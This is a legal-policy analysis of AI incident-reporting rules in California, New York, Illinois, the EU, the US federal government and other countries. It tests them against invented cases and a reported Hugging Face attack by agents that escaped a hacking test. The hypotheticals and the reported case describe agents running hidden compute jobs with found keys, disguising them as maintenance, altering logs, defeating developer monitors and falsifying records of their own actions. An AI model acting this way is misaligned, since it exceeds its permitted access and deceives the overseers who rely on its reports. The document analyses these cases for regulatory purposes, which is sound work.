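| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief |
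| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly report due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York in an earlier version of the bill |

The "reasonable belief" standard may speed up reporting more than the shorter deadline does. Under the Illinois wording, a company cannot wait until its investigation is complete, as OpenAI wanted to do after the Medicare breach. New York's wording is weaker because it joins two starting points with "or", so a company could argue that the deadline runs from its own formal determination, even if it had strong evidence earlier. In both states, though, the belief has to be that a critical safety incident occurred. Even certainty that an agent broke into a website would not start the deadline unless the break-in met that definition.

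Many of Illinois's other requirements begin in 2028, but its duty to report incidents is not delayed. From 2028, the state requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check the company's published framework, including its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents, and whether the company follows it. The audit need not cover the section on incident reports, so the auditor does not have to look for incidents that the company should have reported.

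New York could lower the threshold without a new statute, because its law allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask for reports of unauthorised compute use. Companies could object that a regulator may not bypass a definition that lawmakers chose, and the outcome of such a dispute is hard to predict.

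### The three invented cases

Cases A, B and C each involve a hidden job that cost $2,400. If the agent runs on a model below the compute limit, none of these laws requires a report. If it runs on a frontier model, the developer may still never learn of the job in case A or B, and the deployer has no duty to report it. The rest of this comparison covers only situations where the agent uses a frontier model and its developer knows what happened.

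**Weights.** The agent does not touch any model's weights in any of the three cases. Case C comes closest, because a developer's cluster may also store the weights of its models. The job would be reportable on this ground only if the agent gained unauthorised access to those weights and someone was injured or died as a result.

**Catastrophe.** Case B roughly fits the kind of conduct the definition covers. An agent that uses a found key to run a job on a stranger's machines, with no human supervising it, may well be committing what the law would treat as a cyberattack or theft. But the $2,400 loss is far too small. Exceeding $1 billion would take about 417,000 such jobs in a single incident. At $3 an hour, that is 333 million processor-hours, or 100,000 processors running for about four and a half months. Case A is further from the definition because the deployer gave the agent its key. In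 case C, the agent may have evaded its developer's control, but the loss is the same.

None of the three laws defines **loss of control**, and it is doubtful that an agent that ran one unrequested job and then stopped was ever out of control. Nobody was hurt, either. If the machines in case B had belonged to a hospital, and the job had slowed down a system and led to a patient's injury, that one injury would be enough to require a report, regardless of the size of the bill, provided that the event counted as a loss of control.

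**Deception.** An agent that labels a job as routine maintenance has used a "deceptive technique", but it is less clear that an agent has done so if it only fails to mention the job. The technique must also be used against the developer's controls or monitoring. In cases A and B, an agent that hid the job only from its deployer would therefore not meet the definition. It would also have to deceive the developer, for example by defeating a monitor that the developer runs on its customers' agents.

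Case C is different because the developer is also the operator. If the agent disguised the job or altered the logs during training or ordinary internal work, the remaining question would be whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that a $2,400 job does not demonstrate such an increase. A regulator could reply that an agent able to hide a small job from its developer can probably hide a large one. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the agent defeated monitoring that the developer relies on to catch dangerous behaviour, and weaker if it only gave the job a misleading name.

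### How the threshold has worked so far

The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for defenders of these laws. State officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, considers it unclear whether the attack or any other recent incident qualified (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

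The attack caused no death or injury, and no known loss came near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. It is unclear whether it does. METR's investigators found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. The agents were taking a hacking test that was not designed to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations may not cover them. But the deception was mostly aimed at an automated scorer, which may not count as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". Lawyers could also reasonably disagree about whether some 700 agents joining an attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

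Pho reports that Wiener now thinks the narrower law was a mistake. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* had earlier objected that developers could keep the specifics of a risk to themselves until harm had occurred. This slightly overstates the problem, since the deception clause does not require harm. But the objection is right about loss of control, because a developer whose model escapes and injures nobody has no duty to report the escape itself.

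Defenders can reply that SB 53 was only meant as a start, and that its other duties also produce evidence. Outsiders can check whether companies publish what the law requires. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). But nobody outside the state government could notice a missing incident report in the same way, because incident reports are secret.

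That reply does not justify the incident-reporting part of the law, which was meant to give the government timely information. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, but none clearly triggered the duty to report. A high threshold may keep out trivial reports, but this one also seems to have kept out events that an emergency agency would want to know about. Singer and colleagues, who support the law's general approach, write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

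The public does not know whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53. The yearly report due from January 2027 should give the first official indication, but it does not have to name the companies or describe individual incidents.

Pressure to amend the reporting threshold had grown by early December 2026, but no amendment had passed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

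In December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, Lost Coast Outpost reports. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The Legislature can take it up when it returns in January. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, supports the bill. Its policy director, Andrew Doris, said the existing law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

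Lowering the figure to one would not by itself make case A or B reportable, because nobody was hurt in either. It could matter a great deal in case C. If AB 1 leaves the deception clause as it is, a developer whose agent disguised a job would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of one death or serious injury, which is much easier to establish than a risk to more than 50 people. The bill might also cover an undisguised job, depending on how it defines a loss of control.

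## The view that existing law is enough: cybersecurity, securities and consumer rules

Companies in the United States and the European Union already have to report some computer incidents, whatever caused them. One view is that these rules are enough and AI agents need no reporting law of their own. On this view, a break-in should be treated the same whether a person or a program carried it out, and a separate duty would make companies report the same event twice. The extra duty would also favour large firms, which already employ people to deal with regulators.

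### How far the view goes

The people closest to this view mostly hold a weaker form of it. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in April 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Existing law can apply to AI and still leave gaps, however. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), the privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that federal hacking law could apply to AI companies whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says in the same article that such laws should be "technology neutral", but he would not bring a charge under the current one. Both were discussing punishment for companies, which is separate from requiring disclosure.

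The best evidence of duplication comes from ordinary cybersecurity. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a panel held by Congress's audit office. An AI law that ignored those reports would add to the number required. But a new duty is duplicative only where existing law already requires a report. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, find no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

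Whether the complaint about large firms holds depends on who would have to report. California's law requires only frontier developers to report, so it costs a small deployer nothing. But if every deployer had to report, a ten-person company with one coding agent would need somebody to go through the agent's logs.

### Securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires public companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies may not delay that decision unreasonably. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business.

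The SEC defines an incident broadly. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, it is an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems or the information on them. The definition does not require an intruder, and Casey's *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss* quotes a passage in which the SEC treats accidents as unauthorised occurrences even without any sign of malice. An agent that misuses access it was given can therefore cause a reportable incident, and a company could not avoid the rule by arguing that the agent meant no harm.

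The SEC's rule requires companies to disclose an incident only if it is material. Case A could fit the definition of an incident, since the SEC counts systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, but $2,400 would not matter to a public company's investors. The same goes for the owner of the machines in case B. The deployer in case B has even less to disclose, because the rule covers threats to a company's own systems. A developer in case C might worry more about its reputation than about the money, and the SEC (2023) lists reputational damage among the costs of an incident. If the agent had defeated monitoring that the company advertises to its customers, investors might well want to know. A privately held developer would still have no duty to disclose under the rule.

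Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that a series of related intrusions can require disclosure even if each one is immaterial alone. Ten thousand jobs like the one in case A would cost $24 million, which could be material to a medium-sized company, but somebody would first have to notice that the jobs were related.

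Companies may disclose lesser incidents voluntarily. A 2024 SEC staff statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), encourages companies to file these disclosures under a different heading from the mandatory ones so that investors can tell which incidents are material.

The SEC may also narrow or rescind the rule. It has received a petition to rescind it (*Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*), and its chair, Paul Atkins, has begun a wider review of what companies must disclose. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he says one aim of the review is to avoid requiring companies to disclose immaterial information. That aim is reasonable for a securities regulator, but it shows the risk of relying on investor law to reveal what agents do, since investors and the owners of affected machines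 need different information.

### Personal data and deceptive claims

All 50 American states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Some also require notice to a regulator. California gives companies 30 days to notify the people affected. Most state laws define a breach as unauthorised acquisition of data, but a few, including New York's, also count unauthorised access. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to report most personal data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours.

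An insider can cause a breach under these laws. California makes an exception when "an employee or agent" of a company acquires the data in good faith for the company's purposes and nobody misuses it afterwards. "Agent" has its older legal meaning here, a person or firm acting for another. If a court extended the word to software, the company would still have to show that the software collected the data for the company's purposes, which is difficult when nobody at the company wanted the job done.

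None of the three invented cases involves a leak, so breach laws mostly do not apply. In Case B, if the other company's machines held New Yorkers' personal information and the agent opened those files, that company might have to notify the people concerned. The deployer would not have to tell the company merely because the agent had opened the files.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Merken and Scarcella, it could act against a company that conceals known dangers in its AI systems or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed would go further and treat unauthorised hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice in themselves. The case against a company depends on what it told its customers and, for unfairness, how much injury they suffered. It depends little on whether the agent was an insider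 or an intruder.

The FTC's general power to protect consumers does not require anyone to report an incident when it happens, although the FTC can later impose that duty on a particular company. Uber hid a 2016 data breach while the FTC was already investigating its security. Its 2018 settlement with the FTC required it to report certain future breaches, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation. Hiding the breach was a crime because the investigation was under way, and a company that is not under investigation can usually stay silent about an incident.

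In case A, the FTC might have a claim if the seller had promised that the agent never starts paid jobs without approval and knew this to be false. Case B is harder because the owner of the machines didn't buy anything from the developer or rely on any promise. In case C, the FTC would need a public statement to check, such as one that the company monitors all of its internal agents. The published safety frameworks that California requires may give the FTC more statements of this kind.

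### Critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will be the broadest federal reporting duty, but it has not taken effect. It depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its October 2025 deadline. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can last up to 90 days, so it could run to late December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. The rule's text is not public (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), so the details below come from the April 2024 proposal.

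CISA's proposed cyber rule would require companies to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. According to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), the rule would cover any organisation in 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would probably cover a large AI developer.

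An incident would be reportable if it led to any one of four results, which JD Supra's *CISA Issues Proposed Regs on Cyber* sets out:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a disruption of the company's ability to do business;
- unauthorised access by way of a compromised cloud provider, another company that hosts data or manages systems, or a supply chain.

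CISA reads the statute as covering only incidents that cause actual harm, which excludes those that only put a company at risk, however imminent the danger. A failed attempt to break in would not be reportable, and neither would a missing password that nobody had used and that no longer worked. CISA acknowledges good reasons for covering potential harm, as some other rules do, but concludes that Congress ruled this out.

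The proposal treats insiders and intruders differently. If a gap in a company's access controls gave an employee administrative powers without permission, that access would be reportable only if it produced one of the first three results. The same seems to apply to an agent that exceeds its role inside its own company. The proposal also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith while carrying out a specific request from the system's owner. CISA gives the example of a contractor who misconfigures a device and causes an outage. A deployer might use this exclusion if an agent crashed a system while doing its assigned task, but the exclusion would be hard to apply to a job that nobody assigned.

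Case A and case C would therefore go unreported, because 16 busy processors are a minor disruption at most. Whether case B is reportable depends on where the agent found the key. Suppose the owner of the machines is a hospital group covered by the rule, and the key belonged to an outside firm that manages its computers. CISA lists access through a managed service provider's compromised credentials as likely to be reportable, with no minimum loss. The hospital group might then have to report a $2,400 job. If the key had come from a file one of its own employees left open, the job would probably not be reportable.

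Industry groups expect too many reports. Fein and colleagues write that participants at CISA's hearings in June 2026 warned of too much low-value information, and that many wanted to remove company size as a criterion for who must report. CISA has estimated that its proposal would cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*. The public would see little of the reported information, because reports under CIRCIA are confidential, according to The National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down*, whereas disclosures to the SEC are public.

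### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing. Developing an AI model does not by itself bring a company under it, but selling cloud services does. A covered organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

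Whether an event is an incident depends on its effect on data or services, so an insider's mistake counts as much as an intruder's attack. Unlike CISA's proposal, NIS2 also covers some potential harm. It treats an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Reporting near misses remains voluntary.

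In October 2024 the European Commission set numerical thresholds for cloud providers and several other kinds of digital company. A cloud provider must report, among other things:

- an incident that causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of yearly turnover, whichever is lower;
- a complete outage of more than 30 minutes;
- limited availability for more than an hour that affects over 5 per cent of the service's users in the EU, or over a million of them, whichever is fewer;
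- a suspected malicious action that compromises data related to the service;
- successful, unauthorised and apparently malicious access that could severely disrupt its operations.

Smaller incidents count together if they share an apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months and jointly pass the financial threshold. At $2,400 each, it would take more than 200 jobs to pass that threshold for all but small companies.

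In case A the cloud provider has nothing to report, since its service worked and its customer paid. The law does not cover the developer in case C unless it also sells a listed service, and its loss is too small to require a report even then. In case B, if the other company is a cloud provider, it sees an unknown party using a valid key to run code on its machines, and it may reasonably suspect a criminal. If the key gave enough access to cause severe disruption, the provider would have to send a warning within 24 hours. This duty would arise partly because the provider did not know that an agent was using its machines.

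### Who would report each case

| Rule | Who must report | Covers misuse of permitted access? | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | The affected public company | Yes, if material | No | No | Only if investors would care about the behaviour |
| State breach laws | The company holding the data | Yes, if it exposes personal data | No | Only if the agent opened personal data, and only in some states | No |
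| FTC's powers | Nobody, unless a settlement requires it | Yes, but only to penalise the company | No | No | No |
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | The affected company in a listed sector | Only with serious effects | No | Possibly, depending on the source of the key | No |
| NIS2 | The affected company in a listed sector | Yes, if significant | No | Possibly, if the access looks malicious | No |

In case B, almost any report under these rules would come from the owner of the machines, who knows least about what happened. That made sense when the other party was a criminal intruder, who would not report the intrusion. But an agent's operator is usually an identifiable company with logs, and none of these rules requires it to tell the owner that its agent was responsible. The duplication objection is therefore weak for cases A and C, where there is nothing to duplicate.

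CIRCIA itself addresses the remaining overlap by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. An AI law could copy this exemption but would need better follow-through, because CISA's proposal did not name any existing rule that qualifies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

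### Why hacking law does not fill the gap

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes certain kinds of access to computers a crime and lets some victims sue, but it does not require disclosure. Companies also have no general duty under American law to report their own crimes.

The CFAA fits agents badly because it depends on what a person or company knew and intended. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that accounts of the attack would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", Johnson reports. But that substitution changes the legal question, because courts can attribute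 an employee's intent to the employer and have no settled way to do this with software.

Kajunju answers that intent becomes easier to show with each incident. The first company whose agent broke into a system could claim surprise, but after several such cases no company can. That is plausible, though a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing about a particular break-in. Also, if a published incident helps prove that the company knew what its agents might do next time, its lawyers have a reason to advise against publishing. Stronger criminal liability could therefore leave the public knowing less, unless a separate law required reports and limited their use in court.

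The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a license plate for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held 6–3 that it did not violate the CFAA. Under the ruling, a person "exceeds authorized access" only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court left open whether only technical barriers put something off limits, or whether contracts and written policies can too.

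In case A the deployer supplied the key, so under the reasoning in *Van Buren* the purpose of the job makes no difference. Case C is similar, unless the agent got into a part of the cluster that was closed to it. Even then, a prosecutor would have to charge the developer for what its own software did to its own machines.

Case B looks more like hacking, because no authorized person had given the agent the key. But the CFAA's fraud provision does not apply if the only thing obtained is the use of a computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. One or two $2,400 jobs in a year would fall below that limit, but three would exceed it. Another provision has no such minimum but requires that the intruder obtain information, which an agent might do just by listing the files on the machine. The problem of intent remains under both provisions.

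The owner in case B might do better by suing. A victim can bring a civil claim if its losses reach $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating. A lawsuit can also force the other side to hand over its records, which is a form of disclosure. But the owner does not know whom to sue and would have to find that out first.

### Britain, Australia, China and South Korea

Four other countries rely mainly on general cybersecurity and privacy law. The **United Kingdom** has no AI-specific duty to report incidents. Operators of essential services and larger cloud providers must report within 72 hours any incident that seriously affects their services, and organisations that hold personal data must report most breaches in the same period. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the first of these duties to data centres and companies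 that manage other firms' computers. It would also require a first notice within 24 hours and cover some incidents that could have caused serious harm. Like NIS2, the bill places the duty on the organisation whose service is at risk, so the deployer in case B would have nothing to report.

**Australia** gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report a cyber incident that has a significant impact on an essential service, and 72 hours to report less serious ones. A separate privacy law requires notice of data breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails it had proposed earlier. Australia is perhaps the clearest example of a government adopting the view that existing law is enough. The Medicare breach tested that choice six months later. The infrastructure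 duty falls on the operator of the affected asset, so it would not have required OpenAI to report what its own agent had done.

**China** has the shortest deadlines of the four. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. An incident can qualify by causing direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000), which is roughly the loss from 300 jobs like those in the invented cases. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require companies that offer such services to the public to stop illegal content when they discover it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty concerns what a model produces for users and does not mention an agent's use of computing power. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without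 offering them to the public, as in case C.

**South Korea** requires online service providers to report intrusions within 24 hours of discovering them. The legal definition of an intrusion centres on hacking, malicious software and ways around normal authentication, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent with its own valid key. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more relevant. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California, to set up a system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents and to send the government the results of their risk management. A developer could include a hidden job like the one in case C in that submission, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

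## The view that a broad duty should be read by a regulator: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by four broad kinds of harm. While California's lawmakers tried to list in advance the events that matter, the EU's left more of that decision to regulators, chiefly the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A regulator can apply a broad definition to conduct that lawmakers never considered, such as an agent breaking out of a test, and can publish its interpretation without waiting for a new law. But the company still decides first whether an incident was serious, and the regulator may never learn of those the company judged not to be.

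In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim.

The Act contains two reporting duties, which share one definition of a serious incident.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office if one company made both the model and the system |
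| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| In effect | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
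- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The trigger is based on harm, so an agent can deceive its operator, use a stolen key and delete its logs without causing a serious incident, as long as none of the four harms follows. The threshold is still much lower than California's threshold for a catastrophe, because a single serious injury is enough and the word "indirectly" covers harm that reaches people through someone else's decision.

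The Act does not set a figure for serious harm to property or specify whether property includes money or machine time, whereas California's law expressly covers intangible property. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that companies have complained this makes it hard to build a reporting process.

### Article 55: developers report to the AI Office

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵. The EU duty may therefore cover some Claude models that California's law leaves out.

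The developer of such a model must track serious incidents, document them and report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has published a form for these reports and has made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases, though the AI Office can still investigate them.

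"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Independent experts drafted this voluntary rulebook in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its deadlines for a first report mostly match those in Article 73, with one important addition.

| Type of incident | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
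| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights, whether a thief takes them or the model copies them out itself. This brings the Code close to a behaviour-based trigger, because a break-in can count as a breach without proof of injury or financial loss.

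The Code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that has not traced a break-in to its own model has no deadline yet. OpenAI's staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by 25 July.

The first report can be short. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The full report covers the chain of events, the harm, the model involved, the developer's response and a root cause analysis. It should also mention related patterns, which can include data on near misses. A near miss does not require its own report, so the AI Office would learn of one only if a reportable incident had also happened.

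Signatories also agree to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems. Such a review might have led OpenAI to the RubyGems attack months earlier, because security companies had already published analyses of the packages.

The Code has limited legal force. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on an approved code to show compliance. A developer that misses the five-day deadline has not automatically broken the law, but it would still need to explain why the longer delay was not "undue".

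### Article 73: providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, where "provider" means the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, often using another company's model. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but a general coding agent would not, even though it is far more likely to have credentials for a cloud account.

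*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The two-day limit applies to critical infrastructure and to "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm people in several countries.

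The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A rule like this could have preserved evidence in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI rebuilt a server and unknowingly wiped the agents' first message board. However, a server for software packages is probably not part of an "AI system".

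Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident has its own duty to report it immediately, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the national authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. According to a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a deployer must also notify the provider when it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even without a serious incident. California's law, by contrast, lets a deployer keep what it knows from the developer. The EU duties do not require anyone to tell the owner of the affected machines.

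Article 73 also limits duplicate reporting. If the provider of a system on the high-risk list already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, it reports under Article 73 only incidents that breach rules on fundamental rights.

#### The 2026 changes

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems, six days before they were due to start. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the listed high-risk purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

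Article 73 was not postponed. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates, delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the reporting duty is in a different chapter. But the delayed sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind before December 2027. They also contain the deployer's duty. Even after the new dates, high-risk systems of a type already on the market stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists a further date of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use.

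The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. A company or corporate group that made both the model and the high-risk system must report to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises in this way for breaching any applicable provision, including the duty to report. Reporting to the AI Office should help with agents that developers sell under their own names, because one regulator will see incidents from the whole EU.

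#### The unfinished guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared eight weeks late and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission still presented the text as a draft in May 2026. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the guidance as intended to clarify what counts as serious and what each party must do, so companies still lack the explanation that was meant to make the broad definition workable.

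One criticism of the draft is that it assumes a single system is at fault. Article 73 encourages this assumption, since the provider has to find a causal link between "the AI system" and the incident. But harm from agents may have more than one source. Suppose a purchasing agent from one company and a sales agent from another keep reacting to each other's offers until they exhaust a shared computing service that a hospital relies on. Each provider could truthfully report that its own system worked as designed, or conclude that it had nothing to report.

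Regulators can partly answer this criticism by pointing to the word "indirectly", because a system can contribute to harm without being the only cause. The criticism also applies less to the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents took part but one company ran them all. It is strongest when the agents belong to different companies and no provider can see the others' logs.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

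OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the Act required it to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did, because the attack may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or was hurt, and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta note that it also did not clearly breach rules on fundamental rights or cause serious harm to property.

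The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face was a breach. But Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a fined company could argue that the Commission had added a fifth harm to the Act's list of four.

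Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, take a position between these, holding that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A harm-based definition makes such unreported incidents likely. If a second group of agents gained the same access to the same servers, but touched no personal data and left before anything needed repair, their conduct would be just as alarming, but the case for reporting it under Article 3(49) would be much weaker.

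The narrow reading seems stronger on the wording alone. The four harms look like a complete list, and lawmakers could easily have added cyberattacks. The best argument for the Commission's reading is based on the law's purpose. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks and protect their models against attack, and the AI Office can hardly supervise that work if it does not hear about break-ins. A court might accept this argument, but a company deciding whether to file has no ruling to rely on.

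#### Does the Act cover tests?

A separate objection would defeat the duty even if the attack was serious. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the attack happened during a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He added that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

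An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That comparison is persuasive as policy, since an exemption for testing makes sense only while the effects stay inside the test. It is less certain as law, because although the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, this phrase describes deliberate trials, and nobody at OpenAI chose to test its agents on Hugging Face. The exemption also covers only activity before release, so it would not protect a developer whose escaped agent ran on a model already on sale.

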